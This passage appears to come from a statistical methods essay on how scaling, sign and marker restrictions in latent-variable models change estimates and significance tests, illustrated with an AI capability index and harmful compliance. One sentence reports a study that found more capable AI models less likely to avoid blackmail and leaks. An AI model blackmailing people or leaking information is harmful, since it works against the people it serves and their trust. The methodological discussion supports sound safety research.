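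The statistical program Mplus reverses a latent variable if the negative loadings have a larger sum, ignoring sign, than the positive ones, according to a reply from its support staff quoted in the forum post *Implementing Mplus's approach to reflection invariance (factor analysis)*. With A, B, C and D, the positive loadings sum to 35 and the negative ones to 4, so a higher index means more capable. But if an analyst applied this rule to raw scores and reported D as errors per 10,000 words, D's loading would be -400 and the rule would reverse the index.

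The sign also needs checking in principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores with the largest variance. Reversing the sign of every weight gives a sum with the same variance, so the sign the analyst gets depends on the details of the computation. Before relating the component to a safety outcome, the analyst should check that it rises with the average benchmark score and multiply it by -1 if it doesn't. Researchers in other fields also use what they know about the subject to settle the sign afterwards. In genetics, as *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis* (2021) notes, they can use genes that they already know to be more active in a particular biological pathway.

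### Mirror-image solutions that average to zero

Reflection can make a strong effect disappear in a Bayesian analysis. The analysis produces a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. Software usually approximates this distribution with thousands of random draws and reports their average. If nothing fixes the direction of the index, half of the distribution lies around one solution and half around its mirror image, so the positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

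In the running example, suppose the posterior distribution of $\beta$ has a mean of -6 and an SD of 1 when the direction is known. Without a direction, it has one peak at -6 and another at +6. The mean is 0, the SD is about 6.1, and the 95% interval runs from -7.6 to +7.6. From this summary alone, an analyst would conclude that capability has no clear relation to harmful compliance. The capability estimates are also uninformative, because each model's draws average to zero.

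Setting the mean of the index to 0 and its SD to 1 doesn't prevent the scale from being reversed. Clinton and colleagues explain that this restriction still allows left and right to change places.

In practice the result may be harder to recognise than a zero, because analysts usually run several independent sequences of draws, called chains, and each chain often stays near one solution. If two chains settle near -6 and one near +6, the pooled average is -2, which looks like an ordinary estimate. Convergence checks can catch the problem by comparing the chains. When Chen and colleagues fixed the variances to 1 but left the signs unconstrained, fewer than 3% of their runs passed any of the checks. An index with several capabilities has more equivalent solutions, since each capability can flip sign separately and the capabilities can also trade places. With three capabilities there are 2³ ×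 3! = 48.

A sign restriction removes the second peak only if it separates the two solutions cleanly. Bafumi and colleagues recommend restricting a justice with a clear position, such as the very conservative Antonin Scalia. The centrist Sandra Day O'Connor would be a bad choice because her position is near zero in both solutions. They also suggest plotting the draws of the restricted parameter. If the draws cluster at zero, the restriction is cutting off part of a solution instead of choosing between two. In their own model, they required Republican appointees to be more conservative on average. The estimated difference was 0.4 SDs, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7, which they judged good enough. An analyst of AI models could similarly require capability to rise with training compute, or restrict the loading of benchmark A, but the saturated benchmark E would be a poor choice.

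Erosheva and Curtis (2017), in *Dealing with Reflection Invariance in Bayesian Factor Analysis*, instead let the software explore all the mirror images and then relabel the draws to match a single solution. The relabelling has to include every parameter connected to the latent variable. Chen and colleagues had to extend Erosheva and Curtis's program because it flipped the loadings but not the correlations between latent variables. If an analyst in a safety study flips loadings of -20, -10 and -5 but not the corresponding effect of +6, the capability index will run in the right direction but the effect will have the wrong sign. This makes the predictions wrong, so the error can't be dismissed as a change of scale.

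A dispute in macroeconomics shows how easily analysts can overlook a sign restriction. Baumeister and Hamilton's estimates suggested that US output was more likely to rise than fall when monetary policy raised the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points. They blamed a hidden prior assumption in a method that nearly a hundred prominent studies had used. But fixing the rise at 0.25 points had set the direction of the interest rate change as well as the unit. Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2026), in *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions*, repeated the analysis with the variance of the policy shock fixed to 1, and the estimated output response was symmetric around zero. When they also required the interest rate to rise, the positive response returned.

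The fixed-loading and fixed-variance restrictions on a capability index differ in the same way. Setting A's loading to 1 makes higher values mean more capable, while setting the variance to 1 does not determine the direction. Two analysts could therefore get -0.3 and 0 from the same data, and the conversion formula -6/$k$ would not explain the difference.

### When the zero point changes the sign

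Moving the zero point doesn't affect $\beta$ in the simple outcome equation, but it does affect other coefficients when the equation contains an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on the level of another.

Suppose that developers try to reduce harmful compliance by adding a written safety policy to the prompt. Weaker models misapply the policy and stronger ones follow it, so the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, is

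$$4 - 2C$$

where $C$ is capability in SDs from the average model. The policy backfires for the average model, makes no difference at 2 SDs above average, and helps beyond that. A regression table would list the 4 as the "main effect" of the policy and the -2 as its interaction with capability. But the main effect is only the effect at the point where the index happens to be zero. On an index $C' = kC + s$, the same change is

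$$\left(4 + \frac{2s}{k}\right) - \frac{2}{k}\,C'$$

The first term depends on $s$, so the main effect can take any value at all:

| Where the index has its zero | Change in harmful compliance | Main effect of the policy | Effect for the average model | Effect 3 SDs above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the average model | 4 - 2C | +4 | +4 | -2 |
| 3 SDs above average | -2 - 2C′ | -2 | +4 | -2 |
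| 13 SDs below average (average of 130, SD of 10) | 30 - 0.2C′ | +30 | +4 | -2 |

An analyst using the second index might report that the policy reduces harmful compliance, while one using the third might report that it increases harmful compliance by 30 points. That increase is a prediction for a model 13 SDs below average, and no such model exists.

Freyberger derives a formula of this kind for the effect of parents' investment on a child's later skills. The coefficient on investment depends on the zero point of the skill scale only if investment and current skill interact. The effect of a given investment on the adult outcome of a child at, say, the 10th percentile of skill is the same wherever the zero is set. For AI models, an analyst can report the effect of an intervention at a named model's capability, or set the zero there so that the main effect is the effect at that capability.

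Squared terms create the same problem. Suppose harmful compliance is $30 - 6C + C^2$, where $C$ is capability in SDs above the average model. The coefficient on $C$ is -6, which is the slope at the average model. Moving the zero point up 4 SDs changes the coefficient to +2 but leaves the curve the same.

### Reversals that are not artefacts

An analyst can check whether a change of sign is real by restating both results as predicted differences between the same two models, after confirming which model does better on a familiar benchmark. The +1.5 with D as the marker and the -0.3 with A as the marker both become a predicted difference of -12 points for Q compared with P, so the disagreement in sign was an artefact. The coding of the outcome needs the same check, because an effect of -6 on harmful compliance will appear as +6 if a study measures refusals instead.

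The safety policy's change from harmful to helpful passes this test, because every version of the index predicts that the policy backfires for the average model and helps a model 3 SDs above it. Reflection also cannot explain the negative correlation that Wang and colleagues found between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks, because they measured capability as an average of two knowledge tests on which higher scores are plainly better. An effect can also reverse when analysts compare models within one developer instead of across developers, or when they build the index from different benchmarks. Both choices change the comparison, so stating the index's direction and zero point will not make the two results agree.

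## Standard errors and tests under different restrictions

A coefficient usually comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z statistic, and if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, researchers call the effect significant at the 5% level. This is a Wald test, and most software prints it by default.

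An effect of -0.3 percentage points per point on benchmark A and an effect of -6 percentage points per SD are the same effect in different units, but their z statistics often differ, and sometimes only one of the two estimates is significant.

### Dividing by an estimate

If the effect of capability on harmful compliance is -6 per SD, with a standard error of 3, then z is -2.00 and the p-value is 0.046. If the analyst switches to a unit of exactly 1/20 of an SD, the effect becomes -0.3 and the standard error becomes 0.15, but z is still -2.00 because any fixed scaling factor cancels when the effect is divided by its standard error.

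Making A the marker is different, because nobody knows A's loading exactly. The software has to estimate it, so the reported coefficient is a ratio of two estimates, and both contain errors. The delta method, a standard way to approximate the standard error of such a ratio, shows how much this matters. If the errors $e_\beta$ and $e_\lambda$ are small,

$$\frac{\beta + e_\beta}{\lambda + e_\lambda} \approx \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{e_\beta}{\beta} - \frac{e_\lambda}{\lambda}\right)$$

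Write $z$ for the statistic of the effect per SD and $z'$ for that of the effect per point on the marker. Since $1/z^2$ is the squared relative error of an estimate, taking variances gives

$$\frac{1}{z'^2} \approx \frac{1}{z^2} + \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\lambda)}{\lambda}\right)^2 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta, \hat\lambda)}{\beta\lambda}$$

If A's loading of 20 has a standard error of 4, its relative error is 20%, compared with 50% for the effect per SD. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so $z'$ is -1.86 and the p-value is 0.063. The effect is no longer significant at the 5% level, although the analyst has only fixed the marker's loading at 1 instead of estimating it.

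The last term can move z in the opposite direction. If the models in a sample happen to be unusually spread out in capability, both the loading per SD and the effect per SD will look larger than they are, and the exaggeration cancels in the ratio. An effect per SD therefore has scale error too. With 20 models, the standard error of an SD is about 16% of its value. If the correlation between the sizes of the two estimates is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.23, $z'$ is -2.09 and the p-value is 0.037.

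The z statistic moves much closer to zero with a weak marker. The saturated benchmark E has a loading of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15, a relative error of 150%. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula gives a z of only -0.63 for the same effect. The delta method is unreliable when a loading is this noisy, but software will still report a standard error based on it.

### One coefficient, four standard errors

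Lai isolates this problem with the 75 observations on industrialisation and democracy. To make the standard errors comparable, Lai first fits the model with average loadings of 1 and then fits it three more times, each time fixing different parameters at the values estimated in the first fit. For example, the second fit fixes the loading of industrialisation's first measurement at 0.600 and that of democracy's first measurement at 0.809. The unit is therefore the same in all four fits, and so is the coefficient:

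| What Lai fixes | Coefficient | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loadings | 1.067 | 0.263 | 4.06 | 0.55 to 1.58 |
| First loadings | 1.067 | 0.281 | 3.80 | 0.52 to 1.62 |
| Second loadings | 1.067 | 0.284 | 3.76 | 0.51 to 1.62 |
| Variances | 1.067 | 0.295 | 3.62 | 0.49 to 1.65 |

The four versions fit the data equally well but differ in which parameter the software treats as known. For democracy, the last version fixes the variance that industrialisation leaves unexplained. A fixed loading has a standard error of zero, even though Lai took its value from an estimate, and the uncertainty appears elsewhere in the output. The same applies to anchor models when analysts use them to set the scale of an index.

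Lai then expresses both variables in SD units, which changes the coefficient to 0.460. If the software estimates the SDs along with the other parameters, the standard error is 0.100 and z is 4.59. If Lai fixes the first loadings at values that give both variables an SD of 1, the coefficient is still 0.460, but the standard error is 0.121 and z is 3.80. This z is the same as in the second row of the table because this model differs from that row's model only by fixed scaling constants.

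All of these z values are far beyond 1.96, so they lead to the same conclusion. A borderline effect could lose significance, although its z would fall by less than the z values in the table do. Between the first and last rows, $1/z^2$ rises by about 0.016. If the rise were the same for a weaker effect, a z of 2.00 would fall to 1.94, and the p-value would go from 0.046 to 0.052. With loadings as well estimated as these, only effects with a z between 1.96 and about 2.02 would lose significance. That range is much wider in studies with few models or poor markers.

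Gonzalez (2011) says in *Every one (1) matters when developing structural equation models* that the effect of the choice of restriction can be quite large and can make a significant result nonsignificant or the reverse. The article comments on Gonzalez's 2001 paper with Dale Griffin about this problem. Analysts had assumed that they could ignore the choice because it doesn't affect the overall fit. Klopp and Klößner (2021) show in *The Impact of Scaling Methods on the Properties and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates* that the choice also affects the power of a Wald test, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect.

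### The likelihood-ratio test

Gonzalez and Griffin recommend a likelihood-ratio test instead. The analyst fits the model twice, once with $\beta$ free and once with $\beta$ fixed at 0, and compares the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits:

$$LR = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{free}} - \ln L_{\beta=0})$$

If the log-likelihood is -250.0 with the effect estimated and -252.1 with it fixed at zero, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 4.2. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one restricted parameter, so the effect is significant (p = 0.040). The statistic is the same under every scaling restriction, even with E as the marker, because the choice of restriction changes neither the fit of the two models nor the hypothesis being tested. An effect of zero per SD is also an effect of zero per point on any benchmark.

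The Wald test lacks this property because it uses only the estimate and its standard error, as if the uncertainty followed a symmetric bell curve. If the uncertainty is symmetric for the effect per SD, it generally isn't symmetric for the effect per point on A.

Yuan, Ling and Zhang (2024), in *Scale-Invariance, Equivariance and Dependency of Structural Equation Models*, distinguish two kinds of change. Reporting A's scores as fractions instead of percentages is a change of scale. The estimates and standard errors that depend on A's unit convert by fixed factors, and the z statistics stay the same. Switching the marker from A to B is what they call a change of anchor. The estimates convert exactly and the likelihood-ratio statistic stays the same, but the standard errors don't convert by the same factors as the estimates, so the z statistics change.

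Parameters that aren't directly related to the rescaled latent variable still keep their z statistics. In Lai's output, for instance, the error variance of the first measurement of industrialisation has a z statistic of 4.12 in all four versions.

An analyst can also use the likelihood-ratio test to build a confidence interval, by collecting every value of $\beta$ that the test doesn't reject. Whether this interval includes zero doesn't depend on the restriction. The test may still be inaccurate in a study of only 20 AI models, because its threshold of 3.84 comes from large-sample theory.

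### Constraint interaction

A likelihood-ratio test gives the same result under every restriction only if the hypothesis has the same meaning under each one. The hypothesis that an effect is zero meets this condition, but the hypothesis that two parameters are equal may not. James Steiger described this problem in 2002 and called it constraint interaction.

Steiger (2010), in *Tools for Thinking about SEM Models*, suggests checking whether changing the unit of a latent variable can make a hypothesis true or false. Two loadings on the same latent variable double or halve together, so whether they are equal doesn't depend on the unit. The same holds for two effects of a single capability index, so an analyst can test whether harmful compliance and hallucination fall equally fast as capability rises, provided both outcomes are in percentage points. But if a study has separate latent variables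 for mathematical and coding ability, doubling the unit of mathematical ability doubles its effect per unit and doesn't change the effect of coding ability. The hypothesis that the two abilities have equal effects is therefore not meaningful until the analyst specifies how the two units compare.

One of Klößner and Klopp's two examples comes from a textbook and has 200 observations of two latent variables, each with two measurements. They test whether the two second measurements have equal loadings. With the first measurements as markers, both loadings are 0.625, so requiring them to be equal doesn't worsen the fit, and the chi-square difference (the likelihood-ratio statistic) is 0. With the latent variances fixed to 1 instead, the loadings are 2.121 and 0.866, the chi-square difference is 14.09, and the p-value is 0.00017.

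Both results are correct because the tests compare different quantities. With markers, the test compares ratios of loadings, which are equal. With fixed variances, it compares loadings multiplied by standard deviations, and these products differ.

In the other example, researchers measure one latent variable at two times with the same four measurements, giving 150 observations. They want to know whether the loading of the second measurement has changed:

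| Restriction at both times | Loading at time 1 | Loading at time 2 | Chi-square difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement as marker | 5 | 1 | 145.5 | below 0.001 |
| Third measurement as marker | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth measurement as marker | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.099 |
| Variance at 1 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.018 |
| Average loading at 1 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 26.7 | below 0.001 |

The loading falls, rises or stays the same depending on the restriction. The most extreme result comes from using the first measurement as the marker. Its own loading, in SDs of the latent variable, rises from 0.8 to 5, so every other loading appears to shrink.

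No other restriction would settle the original question, because the hypothesis is true of one set of values and false of another that implies exactly the same covariances. In the textbook example, one set has loadings of 0.625 and 0.625 with variances of 11.52 and 1.92, and the other has loadings of 2.121 and 0.866 with both variances at 1. Klößner and Klopp therefore recommend using constraint interaction as a diagnostic. An analyst who is unsure whether a hypothesis is testable can test it under several restrictions, and if the results differ, the hypothesis isn't testable.

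### Comparing open-weight and closed models

A safety researcher might ask whether capability has the same effect on harmful compliance in open-weight models, which anyone can download, as in closed models. Fitting the index and the outcome equation separately in each group and comparing the coefficients can produce constraint interaction.

Suppose the closed models match the running example, with loadings of 20, 10 and 5 and an effect of -6 per SD. The open-weight models vary less in capability, so per SD of their own group, their loadings are 15, 7.5 and 3.75 and the effect is -4.5. If any one of the three benchmarks is the marker in both groups, the two effects are equal. With A as the marker, for example, both are -0.3 per point. If the variance is set to 1 in each group instead, the effects are -6 and -4.5, because one SD is a larger difference in capability among the closed models.

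Now suppose that B's loading among open-weight models is 10 instead of 7.5, perhaps because the stronger ones had more training on tasks like B's. Then even the markers disagree:

| Restriction in each group | Effect, closed models | Effect, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of A at 1 | -0.3 | -0.3 |
| Loading of B at 1 | -0.6 | -0.45 |
| Mean loading at 1 | -0.51 | -0.47 |
| Variance at 1 | -6 | -4.5 |

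The hypothesis of equal effects is well defined only if one unit of capability means the same thing in both groups. To achieve this, the analyst has to assume that at least one benchmark has the same loading in both. Klopp and Klößner show that the data can't test this assumption for a single benchmark, because a model with one equal loading fits exactly as well as a model with none. With one latent variable, the number of testable conditions is

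$$(\text{groups} - 1) \times (\text{equal loadings} - 1)$$

With two groups and three benchmarks, there are two testable restrictions. An analyst who assumes that the loadings of A, B and C are equal across groups can check whether the ratios between the loadings match, and in the table's example the ratio of B to A does not. The two groups' estimated effects are equal if the analyst assumes only that A's loading is the same in both groups, but they differ if the analyst assumes this only for B. The analyst can't use the data to choose between these two assumptions.

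If the loadings match, Klopp and Klößner advise applying the scale restriction in one group only, as the reference-group method does. In the example where all the ratios match, setting the variance to 1 only for closed models gives the open-weight models an SD of 0.75, and the effect is -6 in both groups. The analyst can then fit the model once with a common effect and once with separate effects, and the likelihood-ratio statistic will be the same under every restriction.

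Klopp and Klößner checked their rule on simulated data with two groups of 300 and six measurements, two of which had different loadings in the two groups. When they required all loadings to be equal across groups and applied the scaling restriction in only one group, eight different restrictions gave identical fits in each of ten samples, even when the marker was one of the two measurements whose loadings differed. When they required only the first loading to be equal but applied the scaling restriction in both groups, the misfit ranged from 0.0195 to 0.0356 on the same data. Setting a second measurement's loading to 1 in both groups also assumes that this loading is equal across groups. Similarly, an analyst who requires equal loadings for open-weight and closed models and sets the variance of capability to 1 in both groups assumes that capability varies equally in both.

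Researchers can also avoid needing a common unit by asking a narrower question, such as whether the effect *per point on A* is the same in both groups. They can check this even if A's loading differs between the groups, as long as both groups take the same test of harmful compliance. The result is about A, though, and may not hold for capability in general.

A comparison between groups can still be sound when a test rejects equal loadings. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* notes that chi-square difference tests can be very sensitive to small differences that barely change the results of interest. If A's loading were 2% higher among open-weight models, a large enough study would detect it, but the effect per point on A would change only from -0.3 to -0.294. With a dozen AI models in each group, the greater risk is that the test will miss a difference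 large enough to matter.

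## Restrictions that change more than the units

The predicted gap between models P and Q has been -12 points under every restriction so far, because the outcome equation is a straight line with a free constant. A new $\beta$ and a new constant can therefore offset any change of scale. Some analyses have no parameters that can do this, so the restriction changes the predictions themselves, and no conversion factor can reconcile the results of two analysts who chose different restrictions.

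### Equations that can't absorb a change of scale

An analyst might regress harmful compliance on the logarithm of the index, assuming that equal percentage increases in capability have equal effects. Percentages depend on the zero point, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed, so the regression's predictions do too. Suppose three models have index values of 100, 120 and 140, and harmful compliance falls by 6 percentage points between the first two. The log equation then predicts a further fall of 5.1 points between the second and third. If the analyst subtracts 90 from every value, the index values become 10, 30 and 50, and the predicted further fall is only 2.8 points.

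These predictions about the same models conflict, and data could show which is closer. The choice of zero point therefore affects the predicted differences and is no longer just a normalisation. Changing the unit still leaves them unchanged, because multiplying the index by 10 adds ln 10 to every logarithm, and the constant absorbs it.

Economists face a more complex version of this problem in models of how children acquire skills. Freyberger worked out the definition of a normalisation for these models. A child's unobserved skill $\theta_t$ in period $t$ and the parents' investment $I_t$ (books, for example) together produce the child's skill in the next period. Test scores depend on log-skill in the same way that benchmark scores depend on capability, and the usual restriction sets one test's loading to 1.

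Researchers mostly choose between two formulas for how skill and investment combine. The trans-log function is linear in logarithms, apart from an interaction:

$$\ln\theta_{t+1} = a_t + \left(\gamma_{2t} + \gamma_{3t}\ln\theta_t\right)\ln I_t + \gamma_{1t}\ln\theta_t + \eta_t$$

If $\gamma_{3t}$ is zero, $\gamma_{2t}$ is the percentage by which skill rises when investment rises by 1%. A nonzero $\gamma_{3t}$ makes investment more or less productive for children who are already skilled. The last term, $\eta_t$, is a random shock.

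The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \left(\gamma_{1t}\,\theta_t^{\sigma_t} + \gamma_{2t}\,I_t^{\sigma_t}\right)^{1/\sigma_t} e^{\eta_t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ determines how easily investment can make up for missing skill. When $\sigma_t = 1$, the two add up, and when $\sigma_t$ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits the result. Skill and investment have the same exponent, which is an important restriction.

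### Years, months and the trans-log function

The trans-log function can still fit after the unit of log-skill changes, but its coefficients will be different. In Freyberger's example, the true values of $\gamma_{1t}$ and $\gamma_{2t}$ are both 0.5 in every period and there is no interaction. The skill measure has a loading of 12, as it might after a conversion from years to months. Setting this loading to 1 in every period changes the coefficient on investment from 0.5 to 6. Read literally, the new coefficient means that 1% more investment raises skill by 6% instead of 0.5%.

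That is a change of units, and a careful reader could undo it. Another standard set of restrictions has an effect that is harder to spot. The analyst sets the loading to 1 only in the first period and requires $\gamma_{1t}$ and $\gamma_{2t}$ to add up to 1 in every period. In the new units, the first period's coefficients are 0.5 on skill and 6 on investment. To make them add up to 1, the analyst divides both by 6.5, which gives 0.077 and 0.923. Repeating the calculation gives investment coefficients of 0.649, 0.565, 0.530 and 0.515 in the next four periods. Investment now looks almost twice as productive in the first period as in the fifth. Its true productivity never changes, but both descriptions fit the data equally well.

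Even with the trans-log function, the restrictions leave many results unchanged. Freyberger proves this for a child's predicted rank in the skill distribution, the effect of investment measured in units of a particular test, and the timing of investment that maximises average log-skill. The timing that maximises the average *level* of skill does depend on the restrictions, because exponentiating log-skill is nonlinear.

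This could mislead a policymaker. In an invented example, one programme gives every child a log-skill of 1, while another leaves half the children at 0 and brings the other half to 1.8. Average log-skill is higher under the first programme, 1 against 0.9, and would be higher in any unit. The average level of skill is $e^1 = 2.72$ under the first programme and $(e^0 + e^{1.8})/2 = 3.52$ under the second, so the second looks better. But if the unit of log-skill is 12 times as large, which divides every log-skill by 12, the average levels of skill become 1.087 and 1.081, and the first programme looks better.

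### Why the CES function is worse

With the CES function, the usual restrictions can contradict the data. Suppose the true formula is $\theta_{t+1} = 0.5\,\theta_t + 0.5\,I_t$, and the skill measure has a loading of 2. An analyst who sets the loading to 1 is working with the square of skill. If skill and investment are both 1, next period's skill and its square are also 1. If both of the analyst's inputs double, squared skill is 2 and investment is 2. True skill is then 1.41, so next period's skill is 1.71 and its square is 2.91. But the analyst's model must predict 2, because doubling both inputs exactly doubles the output in any CES function of the form above.

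No choice of $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\sigma$ removes this conflict. Some versions of the CES function add a parameter for returns to scale, but that doesn't remove it either, because squared skill would need an exponent half as large as investment's. The shape of the function therefore determines the ratio of the two loadings, so researchers who set both to 1 are fixing a ratio they could estimate from the data.

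Freyberger measured the resulting distortion in 500 simulated datasets. The simulation closely follows a CES model estimated by Attanasio, Meghir and Nix. Their estimator sets one skill loading and one investment loading to 1 in every period. The true values of these loadings in the simulated data are also 1, so Freyberger multiplied the skill measures by 2/3 or 2 to test the effect of changing units.

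In the true model, a child who starts at the 10th percentile of skill reaches only about the 26th percentile by the end, even with a large family income split optimally between the two periods. When the measures are multiplied by 2/3, the estimator puts the child at almost the 50th percentile, and when they are doubled, it underestimates the gain. The true optimal split gives the family similar incomes in both periods, but the estimated one concentrates the money in the first period when the multiplier is 2/3 and in the second when it is 2. Freyberger's modified estimator, which estimates the loading of skill instead of fixing it, gives the same results in all three units.

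The same thing happened with real data. Attanasio, Meghir and Nix had concluded that investment improves children's cognitive skills much more at younger ages. They measured investment by standardised spending on books. When Freyberger expressed this spending in hundreds of Indian rupees, the estimated effect was negative at age 5 and larger at age 8. They had also concluded that giving families extra income helps cognition most between ages 5 and 8, which did not hold in the new units either. This second conclusion may well be right, since the modified estimator supports it, but Attanasio, Meghir and Nix reached it only because of the units they used.

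Freyberger also restates the effect of investment in a form that doesn't depend on the scale. With everything else at its median, raising investment at age 5 from the 40th to the 60th percentile moves a child from the 46th to the 51st percentile of skill at age 8.

Economists differ over how many restrictions these models need. Agostinelli and Wiswall (2016), in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, hold that researchers should normalise skill in the first period only, because doing so in every period generally limits how skill can change as children grow up. Freyberger agrees about later periods but shows that, with the CES function, the scale of skill doesn't need to be restricted even in the first period, provided that the scale of investment is fixed. Del Bono, Kinsler and Pavan (2022), in *Identification of dynamic latent factor models of skill formation with translog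 production*, similarly found that with the trans-log function, treatment effects expressed in units of an adult outcome don't depend on the normalisation, but with the CES function they are biased under the standard normalisations.

Changing the unit or zero point of a capability index does not affect the model's fit if the outcome equation has enough free parameters to undo the change. A quadratic with an intercept and a linear term has enough. Without the linear term, the fit depends on where the zero point is set, because shifting the index creates a linear term that the equation omits.

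### Benchmarks that work differently in different groups

Agostinelli and Wiswall trace much of the problem to an ambiguity in test scores. If the average score rises between two ages, the children may have become more skilled, or the test may have become easier for children of the same skill. Standardising the scores within each age doesn't show which happened. They solve this by finding tests that relate to skill in the same way at every age or, failing that, by restricting the production function.

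Groups of AI models raise the same issue. Suppose that harmful compliance falls by 6 percentage points per unit of capability at two developers, X and Y, where the unit is one SD among X's models. Benchmark A has a loading of 20 for X's models and 10 for Y's, perhaps because Y trains heavily on similar tasks and even its weaker models do well. With A as the marker in both groups, the effects are

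$$\frac{-6}{20} = -0.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-6}{10} = -0.6$$

With A as the marker, a paper could report that capability reduces harmful compliance twice as much per point at developer Y as at developer X. This difference arises because a point on A represents twice as much capability at Y. If B and C have the same loadings at both developers, using B as the marker gives an estimate of -0.6 for each.

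A sound marker is not enough if the analyst also forces the other loadings to be equal. Guenole and Brown (2014), in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*, tested this by simulating two groups of 1,000 respondents who answered six questions measuring the latent variable of interest. The question that set the scale worked identically in both groups. In the second group, they halved the loadings of one, two or three of the other questions. In some conditions they also lowered those questions' thresholds, the levels of the latent variable at which people move from one answer to the next. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 216 conditions, which covered several kinds of regression.

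In the simplest regression, the true effect was 0.22 in both groups. Guenole and Brown found these errors in the estimated effect when the model wrongly treated all six questions as equivalent:

| Questions that differ | Loadings differ: group 1 | Loadings differ: group 2 | Loadings and thresholds differ: group 1 | Loadings and thresholds differ: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | -5% | +6% | -7% | +13% |
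| 2 of 6 | -9% | +16% | -12% | +35% |
| 3 of 6 | -11% | +23% | -11% | +44% |

In the worst case, two groups with the same true effect of 0.22 had estimated effects of about 0.20 and 0.32, and only 75% of the second group's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. When the faulty questions measured the outcome instead of the predictor, the second group's effect was underestimated by up to 30%, and only half of the intervals contained the true effect. This matters for studies that combine several safety tests into a latent score.

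The errors were small when Guenole and Brown let the faulty questions have different parameters in each group. The overall test of fit also rejected every statistical model that ignored the differences, so an analyst with this much data would have had a warning. In studies of a few dozen AI models, the test will often miss such differences.

If the loadings at X and Y differ by the same factor on every benchmark, even unlimited data can't reveal the difference. Suppose Y's training halves the loadings of all three benchmarks, to 10, 5 and 2.5. The ratios between them are the same as at X, so a model that assumes equal loadings at X and Y fits perfectly. Under this model, the smaller differences in Y's scores are treated as a smaller spread in capability, and the estimated effects are -6 at X and -12 at Y. Switching the marker doesn't remove the discrepancy, because the estimated effect is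 twice as large at Y as at X with any of the three benchmarks.

Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, call this pattern proportional factor loadings. They simulated two groups of 500 with six measurements, and made every loading in the second group 4/7 of its value in the first. A test of equal loadings at the 5% level rejected equality in 57 of 1,000 datasets, compared with 55 when the loadings were equal. Researchers running other simulations had been surprised to find that tests could get worse at detecting unequal loadings as more of them differed. Proportional loadings explain this, because unequal loadings become harder to detect as they come closer to all changing by the same factor.

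An analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the benchmarks to tell whether Y's models vary less in capability or their benchmark scores change less with capability. New tasks that neither developer could have trained on would help, if scores on them change with capability in the same way for both developers' models.

### When the measurement model is wrong

The one-factor model assumes that benchmarks have nothing in common except capability. Suppose A and B are both coding tests, so some models do well on both for reasons unrelated to general capability. This raises the covariance between A and B from 200 to 250 but doesn't affect C or harmful compliance.

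If software fits all the equations together by maximum likelihood, changing the marker still changes only the units, even though the model is wrong. Every version can produce the same covariances, so every version ends up with the same error. But some estimators give the marker a special role. They put the marker's score in the outcome equation in place of capability, and use another benchmark as an instrument, a variable that lets them remove the distortion caused by the marker's own error. Agostinelli and Wiswall's estimator is of this type. With A as the marker and B as the instrument, the estimated effect is

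$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S,B)}{\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}$$

where $S$ is harmful compliance. In the original running example, this is -60/200 = -0.3, as it should be. With the extra covariance, it is -60/250 = -0.24. The possible combinations now disagree:

| Marker | Instrument | Effect per point on the marker | Predicted difference, Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | -0.24 | -9.6 points |
| A | C | -0.3 | -12 points |
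| B | A | -0.48 | -9.6 points |
| B | C | -0.6 | -12 points |
| C | A | -1.2 | -12 points |
| C | B | -1.2 | -12 points |

C is the only marker that gives an unbiased estimate with either instrument, because its error is unrelated to the errors in A and B. Using both instruments at once, as is common, also gives an unbiased estimate with C as the marker, but a biased one with A or B.

Bollen and colleagues propose criteria for choosing a marker, and the table applies them to AI benchmarks:

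| Criterion | What it means for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| High face validity | Its content plainly tests general capability |
| High correlation with the latent variable | Its scores track capability closely, unlike those on a saturated benchmark |
| Factor complexity of one | It depends on general capability alone, and not also on, say, vision |
| No correlated errors | It shares no special subject or format with another benchmark in the index |
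| No direct effects with other measurements | Its score doesn't influence another benchmark's score, or the reverse |
| Few significant overidentification tests and modification indices | Statistical checks find little conflict between it and the rest of the model |
| Invariance across groups and time | It has the same loading for every developer and release year |

The criteria can conflict. C has no correlated errors, but if it is a narrow test of trivia, A may have better face validity. Bollen and colleagues note that the choice matters less when all the measurements have essentially the same properties, which is unlikely for a collection of AI benchmarks.

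### Penalties and priors

Many AI models have scores on only a few benchmarks, and their estimated capabilities can be extreme. Analysts often counter this with a penalty on large values. In the linear model with intercepts removed, a squared penalty means choosing the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{m,j}(y_{mj} - \lambda_j C_m)^2 + w\sum_m C_m^2$$

where $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Rescaling the index by $k$ doesn't affect the first sum, because $\lambda'_j C'_m = \lambda_j C_m$. But it multiplies the second sum by $k^2$. Changing from SDs to points on A makes the penalty 400 times as large, even though the analyst hasn't touched $w$.

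To see the consequences, take a model that has a score only on A, 10 points above average, and treat the loadings as known. The capability that minimises the criterion is $10\lambda_A/(\lambda_A^2 + w)$, so the model's predicted score on A, relative to the average, is

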